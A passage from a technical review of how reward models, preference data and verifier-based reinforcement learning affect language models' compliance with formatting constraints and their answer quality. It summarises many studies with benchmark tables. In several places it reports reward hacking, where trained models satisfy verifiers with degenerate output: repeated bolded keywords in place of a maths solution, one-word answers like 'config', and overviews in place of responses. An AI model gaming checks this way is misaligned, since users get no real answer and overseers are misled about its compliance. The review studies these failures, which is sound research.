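| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | 0.133 |

Wen and colleagues summarize their results by comparing scores of 0.755 for humans and 0.609 for Gemini 3 Pro with less than 0.2 for every dedicated reward model. This comparison mixes the two tests, because the humans and Gemini 3 Pro had the checklist and the reward models did not. Without a checklist, the gap is still large, with the best general model scoring 0.513 and the eight dedicated reward models between 0.020 and 0.133. If we ignore ties, the best general model ordered about 76% of pairs correctly, and the best reward model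 about 57%.

The checklist test isolates the ability to detect violations, because every constraint counts equally in the score and a judge can go wrong only by misjudging individual constraints. Wen and colleagues measure this ability with the F1 score, which for violations combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge flags. Humans reach 0.744 on violated constraints, Gemini 3 Pro 0.681 and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.335. On constraints that the response met, Llama's F1 is 0.845, but a judge that marked every constraint as met would get roughly 0.85, because the responses meet about three quarters of them.

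More computation improves detection. Switching off GLM-4.6's reasoning mode lowered its correlation on the checklist test from 0.422 to 0.284, while a majority vote over five runs raised it to 0.484. A conventional reward model uses neither reasoning nor voting. It processes the response once, with no intermediate steps for counting words or checking for repeated ones.

### Missed violations or discounted ones

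A reward model may score a noncompliant response higher because it does not detect the violation, or because it detects the violation but gives the content more weight. In the first case, the model needs help with checking, such as a checklist, a verifier or room to reason. In the second, developers need preference labels or reward weights that penalize violations more heavily.

Results from Peng and colleagues help to estimate the penalty. Their benchmark (the other one named IFBench) has 444 pairs of GPT-4o responses to prompts with several constraints. In each pair, one response meets all the constraints and the other breaks at least one. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the compliant response higher in 78.7% of pairs when the other response broke three or more constraints, in 69.2% when it broke two, and in 59.8% when it broke one. With a single violation, all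 six conventional reward models scored the compliant response higher in only 54% to 60% of pairs, not far above chance.

If the differences in score between two responses follow a bell curve, the Skywork model's accuracies correspond to average deductions of about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation per violation. This penalty is small compared with the ordinary variation between two answers from the same model.

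Another explanation fits almost as well. If the reward model detected only three in ten violations but deducted a full standard deviation for each one it detected, its accuracies would be about 75%, 69% and 60%. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the reward model applies a small penalty to every violation or a large penalty to only some.

Adding a verifier also doesn't show whether a reward model fails to detect violations or detects them but penalizes them too little. Peng and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes a Python check for each constraint and adds the result to a reward model's score. The system's accuracy on their benchmark was 75.5% with these checks and 60.4% without them. The checks would help in either case, because they both detect violations and penalize them.

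IF-RewardBench gives better evidence, and it favors the explanation that models miss violations rather than detect them and give them too little weight. Strong judges make many errors even on the checklist test, where they don't have to weigh anything. Removing the checklist lowers Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.572 to 0.513, although weaker judges lose more. Because the pairs are similar in quality, a reward model that detected most violations and gave them even moderate weight should score far above 0.133. For dedicated reward models, this explanation is an inference, since the checklist test cannot be run on them.

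Judges also make errors in weighing conflicting instructions. In one subset of IF-RewardBench, the system prompt often conflicts with the user's message, and the better response is the one that follows the system prompt. Most judges do worse than chance on this subset. The newer Skywork model scores −0.489 and GLM-4.6 scores −0.568, while a judge that detected no difference between the responses would score near zero. These judges evidently detect a difference but rank the responses in the wrong order, and Wen and colleagues find that they tend to favor the response that obeys the user.

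RewardBench 2 and IF-RewardBench deliberately exclude pairs in which the compliant response is much worse, so neither tests the main conflict between content and form or shows how large a quality advantage would outweigh a detected violation. For the tiramisu prompt, though, both explanations predict the same ranking. If the reward model misses the repeated words, it scores only the recipes' content and style, and the full recipe probably wins. If it detects the repetition but gives it little weight, the full recipe also wins.

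### Why a biased scorer may not produce an equally biased policy

Malik and colleagues also found that, across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. Higher scores did not reliably lead to better policies in reinforcement learning, where they used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 69 produced nearly identical policies, which averaged 59.5 to 60.7 on nine tasks, compared with 54.1 before training. Two reward models that scored higher, about 72, produced policies that averaged only 54.5 and 55.8. According to Malik and colleagues, the likely reason is that these two reward models were built on a different model from the one being trained.

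One scorer can also be much better than another at ranking responses but select only slightly better ones. Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.513 on the benchmark, and the newer Skywork model had 0.133. When Wen and colleagues had each pick the best of eight responses, Gemini's picks met 85.4% of the constraints and Skywork's met 81.7%.

Benchmark scores predict training results poorly partly because ranking tests ignore the size of score differences. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still lead to different policies. With $\beta = 0.25$, a 0.64-point bonus for lists multiplies the odds of a list by about 13 at the optimum, while a 0.1-point bonus multiplies them by only 1.5. A ranking test on otherwise equal pairs gives reward models with either bonus the same result. The bonus's effect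 also depends on the policy's existing habits, because it cancels out if every response in a GRPO group is a list.

A policy can also learn to exploit features that the test did not measure. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to a reward model's score and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the result with GRPO. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither of these side effects occurred. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that works from one that leads the policy to exploit another feature instead. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine responses from a policy trained on the corrected reward.

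## Training experiments with preference data

A reward model's biases may not carry over to the policy, so researchers have to train a policy on preferences to learn how those preferences affect its responses. The experiments below differ mainly in how the researchers chose the preferred response in each pair, and that choice can change compliance far more than ordinary preference training does.

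### Longer answers in early RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a conversation, and the losing reply came from a prompt that asked for a worse one, such as an unhelpful answer. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

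The reward also rose, and Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise came from length. They sorted responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. If training only lengthened answers, the average reward in each band would stay the same, and the overall average would rise because more answers fell into the high-reward bands. This nearly happened on WebGPT, where the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, or 2% of the total. The within-band share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

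The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%. Length still accounted for most of the gain, which was only 0.20 in total.

Another experiment used PPO with no learned preferences. The reward was $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length. For WebGPT, $L$ was 156 tokens, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5 and a 156-token answer scored 1, regardless of content. Simulated annotators built from language models then compared the trained models with the supervised model they started from.

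| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight supervised responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT and RLCD, the methods in the last two rows both produced longer answers than the length reward with a KL penalty did, but won less often. This counts against the obvious explanation that the annotators also favor length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things in more detail. The length reward is much like a verifier that gives partial credit, and optimizing it here seems to have improved the content somewhat, because the easiest way for the model to write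 more was to explain more. A reward for short answers would not have this side effect.

Changing PPO to stop outputs from getting longer had limited success. On WebGPT, strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards and excluding long outputs each reduced the average length to between 120 and 128 tokens, still above the original 100, and lowered the final reward. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped training from progressing in two of the three settings.

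Changing the preference data worked better in one case. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from Stack until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the standard PPO policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the reward model still strongly favored longer answers.

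These were small models with weak reward models, and length explains less of the gains in later work. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) covers Tülu 2, an earlier open model family from the group behind Tülu 3. DPO raised Tülu 2's win rate against GPT-4 by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Against GPT-4 answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% of the original gains.

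### Word limits that reverse the label

A longer answer breaks no constraint unless the prompt sets a limit. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, added limits to AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 general prompts on which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts, GPT-4o on 39.0% and Claude 3 Opus on 37.0%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much weaker model, exceeded it on only 7.0%, so neither strength nor chat training in general explains the failures. (The word counter treats "I'd" as two words, so some violations may be a matter of a word or two.)

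To train models to obey length limits, Yuan and colleagues edited the prompts in an existing preference dataset and kept the responses unchanged. Suppose a labeler preferred a 300-word tiramisu recipe to a 60-word one. Their method turns this comparison into two new pairs. In one, the prompt sets a limit of 310 words, which both recipes meet, so the long recipe still wins. In the other, the limit is a random number between 60 and 300, such as 150. The long recipe breaks this limit, so the short one wins. If the labeler had preferred the short recipe, it would win both times.

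The two new pairs rank the same two texts in opposite order, so a model has to use the number in the prompt to fit both. Favoring long answers or short ones would fit only one pair.

Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 human-ranked pairs from the OpenAssistant dataset and dropped 223 in which the responses differed by fewer than ten words. The human rankers had preferred the longer response in 1,894 of the remaining pairs, and each of these yields one reversed pair. (The paper reports 1,083 reversed pairs, but that is the number of pairs in which the rankers had already preferred the shorter response.) Yuan and colleagues then ran DPO on the original pairs alone and on the original and reversed pairs together. The table shows how often the models exceeded the limit.

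| Starting model | Before training | DPO on original pairs | DPO with length-limit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Training on ordinary preference pairs had no consistent effect on length-limit violations. Adding the length-limit pairs reduced violations in every case, with the same loss function and responses. On prompts without a limit, the new pairs made the answers of both Llama 2 models slightly longer than ordinary DPO did and those of both Llama 3 models shorter, so they did not simply teach brevity. A version of DPO that penalizes length in general did worse, and in its best run Llama 2 70B Base still broke 45.0% of the limits.

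The models trained on length-limit pairs also handled much tighter limits. When Yuan and colleagues cut every limit to a tenth of its original length, the Llama 2 base model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them, while the one trained with length-limit pairs broke fewer than 10%. But the test prompts state the limit in the same words as the training prompts, and the limit is always a maximum, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would obey a differently worded limit or a minimum.

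Nearly all of the improvement on the length-limited benchmark seems to come from more answers meeting the limit, and the compliant answers did not get visibly worse. On this benchmark, an answer over the limit automatically loses, and the judge compares the others without seeing the limit. The Llama 2 base model's win rate rose from 4.6% with ordinary DPO to 13.6% with the new pairs. Dividing each figure by the share of answers within the limit gives win rates of about 13.5% and 14.6% among compliant answers. For the Llama 3 base model, the same calculation gives 11.9% and 11.8%. These comparisons are rough because the two versions of each model complied on different sets of prompts. It makes sense that quality held up, because the short winners in the training data are ordinary answers that someone wrote to the request rather than text produced to satisfy a check.

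### The same prompts with different labels

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, unlike Yuan and colleagues, and varied how the preferred response was chosen. They sampled pairs of responses to real users' messages from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and labeled the preferred response in each pair using a reward model (Skywork or ArmoRM), a larger language model as judge, or checklists. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labeled pairs with DPO.

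To make a checklist, the larger model lists the ways several responses of varying quality could fail the prompt. It then scores a response from 0 to 100 on each item, such as whether the text contains a certain word. If a program can check the item, the program's result is averaged with the model's score. The response with the higher weighted score is treated as the preferred one.

The table gives the share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every constraint, along with the AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

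| Source of labels | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, four fixed criteria | 69.1 | 71.5 | 33.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 73.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 36.2 |

All the label sources except the checklists lowered the strict score, by 2.3 to 4.5 points. The model trained on Skywork labels comes closest to what the reward model tests predict. People would probably like its answers better, but it breaks more constraints under strict scoring.

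With Skywork labels, however, the loose score rose slightly. The gap between the two scores grew from 2.5 to 7.8 points, so most of the additional strict failures must be responses that would pass without their first or last line or the asterisks for bold and italic type. The model could apparently still meet the constraints, but it added introductions, closing remarks or bold type to more of its answers, which break rules such as a ban on commas or a required first word. These responses still fail for a user whose software reads the output.

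On FollowBench, too, preference training did not simply favor content over form. This benchmark adds constraints to a prompt one at a time and mostly uses a language model to judge whether the response meets them. Content constraints require the answer to cover or consider something in particular. Training on Skywork labels lowered the score on these from 60.0 to 52.8, while slightly raising the score on format constraints, from 60.0 to 62.7. So training on a reward model's labels can also lead a policy to favor generally good answers over ones that meet specific demands about content. With checklist labels, the content score rose to 66.4.

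Some of these differences may be noise, since Viswanathan and colleagues report moderate variation between training runs on IFEval. The methods also trained on somewhat different pairs, because each kept the 40% with the largest differences by its own scores. Checklist training is also vulnerable to reward hacking. In early runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the team added an item to every checklist that requires the answer to address the request directly.

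The source of preference labels also affects response length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO on preference labels from GPT-4o with DPO on labels that always favor the larger model's response. Training on the GPT-4o labels led to answers about 200 characters longer.

Developers now filter preference data by response length. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scored responses for helpfulness, and the developers dropped any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The *Olmo 3* team also controlled length during DPO, which lowered benchmark scores at that stage but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. However, such a filter may make constraints harder to teach. It would discard a pair containing a page-long recipe and a 27-word one, whichever was preferred, and Yuan and colleagues used such pairs to teach word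 limits.

Another option is to make separate preference pairs for constraints. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a reward model scores responses for writing tasks, while people construct and label the constraint pairs by hand. The developers cite length control as a typical success.

### When both scores rise

Preference training can improve both compliance and general answer quality. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before and after its preference stage. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge to rate general answer quality, rose from 12.4 to 33.5. Its compliance scores also rose, from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval and from 20.7 to 25.5 on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraint types.

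This result shows that one round of DPO can improve both, but it isn't evidence that ordinary preferences teach compliance, because the developers had included many prompts with constraints in the preference data. It is unclear how much of the IFEval gain came from those prompts, because the two checkpoints differ by the whole preference dataset.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports small effects, which are more typical. The base model met all constraints on 52.7% of IFEval prompts, and DPO raised this to 54.9%. Five other established methods, most of them variants of preference training, reached between 53.5% and 54.3%. The paper's own method, which selects training data by agreement among several evaluators, reached 57.3%. These are averages over four runs with standard deviations below one point, so the gains are probably real. The Qwen model that Viswanathan and colleagues trained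 had already been tuned by its developers to follow instructions and started 20 points higher, so it may have had more compliance to lose.

The algorithm can matter too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) ranks it second to the preference data. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO beat DPO by at most 1.2% in general domains. Results in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) suggest the algorithm can have a larger effect. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct with a mix of DPO and supervised fine-tuning raised its compliance score on IFEval from 49.4 to 65.8, while training the same starting model using DPO with a correction for length lowered it to 46.8.

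### Pairs that verifiers rank

When a program picks the winner of each pair, DPO becomes another way to train on verifiers.

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied which preference pairs work best. They wrote 23 verifiable constraint types that differ from those in IFEval and combined four to six of them in each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced 64 responses per prompt, and the verifiers scored each response by the share of constraints it met. The model scored 71.7 on IFEval before training and between 72.4 and 80.1 after DPO, depending on the pairs.

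The gap between winner and loser mattered most. On prompts with four constraints, winners that met all four gave an IFEval score of 79.2 when the losers met one and 74.1 when the losers met three. Winners that met only three gave 79.0 when the losers met none, so the winner doesn't have to meet every constraint. The losers matter too, since supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone reached 74.8, compared with 78.7 for DPO on the same pairs.

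Models trained on very hard prompts, with six constraints, did worse than models trained on prompts with four, sometimes even on test prompts with six. Kim and colleagues also used a tree search to build pairs of responses that share an opening and then differ. These pairs gave slightly better and more stable results, perhaps because the two responses differ in fewer ways unrelated to the constraints.

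Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and verifiers. They built the DPO pairs from the responses of five other models, and the preferred response in each pair met every constraint. They started both methods from the supervised Tülu 3 8B model, and again from its preference-trained version.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
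| Supervised | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Supervised | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Preference-trained | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| Preference-trained | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

(The starting scores come from a separate evaluation in the same paper, so small differences from them may not mean much.)

The GRPO model scores about nine or ten points higher than the supervised and DPO models on IFEval, whose constraint types are included in the training recipe. On IFBench, it leads the supervised model by 3.4 points and the DPO model by 1.3. IFBench has 300 prompts, so these leads amount to about ten and four prompts, and either could be due to chance. GRPO clearly taught the practiced constraints better, but it is uncertain whether it also generalized better than DPO in this experiment.

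The comparison also changes more than the loss function. The DPO pairs contain other models' writing, while GRPO corrects the model's own current mistakes. DPO uses one winner and one loser per prompt, while GRPO uses a group of responses and can give partial credit. Any of these differences could explain the gap on IFEval. The difference between human preferences and verifiers can't explain it, because verifiers supplied the signal in both cases.

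Usable pairs were hard to find because each needed one success and one failure on the same prompt, and the models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Each prompt had up to five constraints. Qwen-72B, the best of the five models, met all of them in only 26% of cases, compared with 21% for Llama 3.1 405B and 6% for Llama 3 8B. Among the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five. Pyatkin and colleagues ended up with 31,751 prompts that had usable pairs.

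GRPO can learn from some of the prompts that this procedure discards. If the best response to a five-constraint prompt meets three and the others meet two, the best one still gets a higher reward. But Pyatkin and colleagues used the prompts with usable pairs for both GRPO and DPO, so GRPO didn't have this advantage in the comparison. DPO could also use more of the hard prompts if the pairing rule were looser, since Kim and colleagues got equally good results when the preferred responses missed a constraint.

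Another obstacle is checking constraints that have no existing verifier. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), a language model writes a verification function for each constraint. The function must run without errors and get more than 80% of six test cases right, meaning at least five. A response counts as a winner only if it passes every function for its prompt. This extends verifier-ranked pairs to many more kinds of constraint, but some of the functions will be wrong, and the language model that writes them also writes the test cases.

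Neither Kim and colleagues nor Pyatkin and colleagues report how well the DPO models trained on verifier-ranked pairs answered the requests. Kim and colleagues use "quality" to mean the share of constraints met. If the verifier ranked the four-word tiramisu answer above another response, DPO would make that answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues avoided most of this risk by using short answers that people had already ranked highly. When a model generates its own responses and a verifier alone picks the winners, the ranking doesn't account for how well the responses answer the request.

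## Training experiments with verifier rewards alone

The studies of verifier-ranked pairs measured how many constraints the trained models met but not how well they answered the requests. Several reinforcement learning studies measured both. In the runs below, the reward comes mostly from programs that check only the form of a response.

### The IF-RLVR recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues build each training prompt by drawing a request at random from the public data for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning and appending one to six constraints of the IFEval and IFTrain types. They exclude combinations on their list of contradictory constraints. Many of the constraint types are templates with a blank for a value, such as a keyword or a maximum number of sentences, which they fill at random. Most of their experiments use 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts.

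Each constraint has its own verifier, and the reward for a response is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of verifier $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. If these are all 1, a response that meets three of four constraints earns a reward of 3, however well or badly it answers the request. GRPO then compares 16 responses to each prompt and updates the model. A typical run takes 2,000 steps, or about a day on eight GPUs.

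Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts never have more than three. The best training prompts therefore contain far more constraints on form than most users would include. The reward depends on every one of these constraints, but not on whether the response fulfills the request itself.

Developers still use this recipe. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1,400-step run that starts from a DPO model. The run has no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier way of answering.

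### The main run on Tülu 3

Pyatkin and colleagues' main run starts from the preference-trained Tülu 3 8B model. The table also includes the released Tülu 3 8B, which started from the same checkpoint but had a much milder final stage that used verifiers for both mathematics and constraints.

| Benchmark | Preference-trained model | After IF-RLVR | Released Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (practiced constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 82.4 |
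| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | 87.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 | 69.0 |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for IFBench after training, but its tables list that score for a different model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.)

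AlpacaEval 2 prompts are general requests with no added constraints, so the drop on this benchmark means that training on constraints made the model's answers worse even when nobody had asked for a particular form. IF-RLVR reversed more than half of the model's gain on the benchmark from preference training. Scores on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed little, so the model seems to have kept most of what it knew but become worse at writing answers that people would like.

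Verifier rewards don't always lower the AlpacaEval 2 score. The released model's score rose slightly, but its compliance gains were also much smaller than those above. Its training run used PPO and fewer prompts, half of them mathematics, and any of these could explain the difference.

The same paper reports much lower scores for a Qwen2.5 7B model after IF-RLVR, including 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to starting from a base model, which had no earlier post-training. They have no comparable scores from before IF-RLVR because the base model lacked a chat template, so these results don't show that IF-RLVR harmed the model.

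To measure response quality on the constrained prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from each prompt and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well the response answered the rest. On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, GPT-4.1 rated responses from before IF-RLVR higher than those from after it. Some of this decline may be an unavoidable result of meeting the constraints.

That excuse does not apply to an output that they print as an example of overoptimization. The request is the flower-shop problem mentioned earlier, in which a shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan off the price. A little algebra gives the best price cut as 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. Besides the 972 words and the repeated "interview", the constraints require four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model responded by repeating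 the required words in bold: call, implement, physical, shoulder, interview, interview. At six words a round, it needs 162 rounds to reach the minimum length, and it meets the other constraints long before that.

The prompt is awkward because few people want a 972-word answer to a short problem. The model could still have included the price cut and the profit, but it left them out because including them would not have changed its reward. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report how often training produced outputs like this one.

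### Five more runs

Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with five model configurations: Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, each with and without a thinking mode in which the model reasons before answering, and the preference-trained Tülu 3 8B. They used 95,373 of the prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released, each with one to five constraints, and a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality.

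In all five configurations, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose, on average from 26.98% to 44.93%, and response quality fell, on average from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Runs with the same prompts, algorithm and settings, but a reward that also depended on content, kept quality at 4.59. This is good evidence that the verifier-only reward, rather than GRPO or the unusual training prompts, caused the decline.

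Quality fell most, by 2.05 points on average, on prompts where the model failed the verifier before training and passed it afterward. In one example, a user asks what preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads are, and wants a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B described all four but left out the markers, and the judge gave it 5 out of 10. After training, it wrote the four terms with a marker before each and no definitions. This response passed the verifier, but the judge gave it 1. The model could have met the constraint and still defined the terms by putting each definition after a "!?!?".

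Quality also fell by the 1.26 points mentioned earlier in cases where the model had already met the constraint before training. In these cases, the earlier response shows what the model could write while complying. For example, a user asks what a Python function does and adds that no word may appear more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short, accurate explanation that passed the verifier and scored 7. After training, it answered only "config", which also passed but scored 1.

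Quality fell furthest on word-level constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. The models had followed these constraints least well before training and improved most at following them. Their responses also became much shorter, which fits the earlier argument that short answers are safer under such rules. We should also expect the largest unavoidable loss of quality on these constraints, since even a skilled writer would struggle to explain much in words of two, three, five or seven letters.

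### Do the judges just dislike short answers?

The judge may have marked down fine answers for being short, since its instructions list depth among the criteria and the trained models often write less. The average response from Qwen3 1.7B with thinking disabled shrank from 485 to 152 tokens, while its quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16.

Some of the text that verifier training removes is no loss, such as an introduction when the user wants only a JSON object. *SciIF* (2026) compares Qwen3 8B with a version trained with verifier-based reinforcement learning on scientific questions. The trained version passed 450 of IFEval's 541 prompts under strict scoring, up from 435. It passed 48 prompts that the original had failed, so it must have failed 33 that the original had passed. On the prompts it newly passed, it wrote fewer introductions and comments about its own answer, and elaborated less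 where the instructions called for a tightly limited output. In the checklist study, preference training on a reward model's labels had added much the same material to the Qwen model.

But length alone doesn't earn a good score from the judge. In a separate run, Yoon and colleagues added a reward for text to which the original model assigned high probability, and the responses grew to an average of 1,677 tokens. Much of that text was repetition, and the judge gave the responses an average score of 1.91, lower than the short answers received. This result doesn't show, however, that the judge scores short, complete answers fairly.

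ComplexBench is a better check because it uses specific questions about each response instead of one overall score. Its Utility questions cover usefulness and factual accuracy, and its Format questions cover form and length.

| Model | Utility, before | Utility, after | Format, before | Format, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.09 | 40.93 | 50.70 | 50.45 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, thinking | 54.86 | 50.91 | 51.47 | 55.10 |
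| Qwen3 4B | 60.31 | 52.64 | 55.59 | 55.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 63.27 | 62.60 | 57.72 | 63.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.89 | 49.99 | 51.43 | 55.35 |

Utility fell in all five configurations, by about 6 points on average, though the drop for Qwen3 4B with thinking is small enough to be noise. A preference for long answers could still affect a few of these questions, but it is much less likely to explain the whole pattern. This pattern, along with answers like "config" that no reasonable judge would accept as an explanation, makes it very likely that the trained models actually answer worse. It is unclear how much of the 1.55-point drop in the judge's average score is due to brevity alone.

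The damage also varies widely between models. Yoon and colleagues tested models on nine measures from three benchmarks with broader instructions. Verifier training lowered all nine for Qwen3 1.7B without thinking but raised six for Qwen3 4B with thinking. This roughly fits the reward formula, since a model that already gives full, compliant answers has more good behavior for the verifier to reinforce. Larger size alone doesn't prevent the damage, since Tülu 3 8B, the largest of these models, improved on only two measures.

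At both Qwen sizes, the thinking version improved on more measures than the version without thinking. Reasoning first might help a model work out how to fit a real answer into the required form.

### Larger models and developers' own runs

Verifier rewards have had similar effects in larger models. In *QUBRIC* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The table compares this starting model with two versions of it, one trained with rewards from programs that check constraints and the other with a reward model's scores and a length penalty.

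| Benchmark | Starting model | Verifier reward | Reward model with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.0 | 89.4 | 79.6 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 71.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 51.6 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| MultiChallenge | 40.2 | 45.4 | 41.8 |

Arena-Hard uses a judge model to compare answers to open-ended prompts, and MultiChallenge tests multi-turn conversations. The verifier-trained model complied more often on IFEval but gave worse answers to Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, while the other model complied less often and answered those prompts about as well as before. These results are what one would expect if each reward favored what it measures.

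The other results were mixed. Creative writing got worse by the same amount under both rewards, but the verifier-trained model improved at multi-turn conversation. Its average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning barely changed, from 56.4 to 56.7. As with Tülu 3, open-ended writing declined but reasoning did not. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions as baselines for their own method, so they may not have tuned either very carefully. Training on the reward model was also unstable, because responses quickly grew longer than the benchmarks allowed, even with the length penalty.

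Developers at NVIDIA ran into the same problem while building models for release. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), using only the verifier as the reward lowered Arena-Hard scores in early experiments. The developers attribute the drop to the verifier giving full reward to a badly written summary as long as it stays under the word limit.

Successive training stages had opposite effects on their 8-billion-parameter model, which has both thinking and non-thinking modes. Preference training raised its Arena-Hard score from 70.0 to 90.1 and lowered its IFEval score from 70.8 to 50.1. Training on constraints then raised IFEval to 90.4 and lowered Arena-Hard only to 88.0. That drop probably understates how much verifier rewards lower Arena-Hard scores, because the developers trained on constraints only in the non-thinking mode and measured Arena-Hard in the thinking mode.

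They chose the non-thinking mode because they suspected a model would be more likely to exploit the verifier when thinking. Yoon and colleagues' thinking models suffered less, which suggests the opposite. The models, data and earlier training all differ between the two studies, so it is hard to tell whether thinking helps or hurts in general.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the next version, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved verifier training to the start of reinforcement learning and used the verifier as the only reward. They accepted that this could lower Arena-Hard scores because they expected later stages to restore them. They had also found that, unlike the earlier model's preference stage, their preference training barely affected instruction following.

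### When the verifier checks the answer

Verifiers for mathematics check the final answer and usually ignore the form of the response. If training neglects whatever the reward leaves out, reinforcement learning on mathematics should make models worse at following instructions about form.

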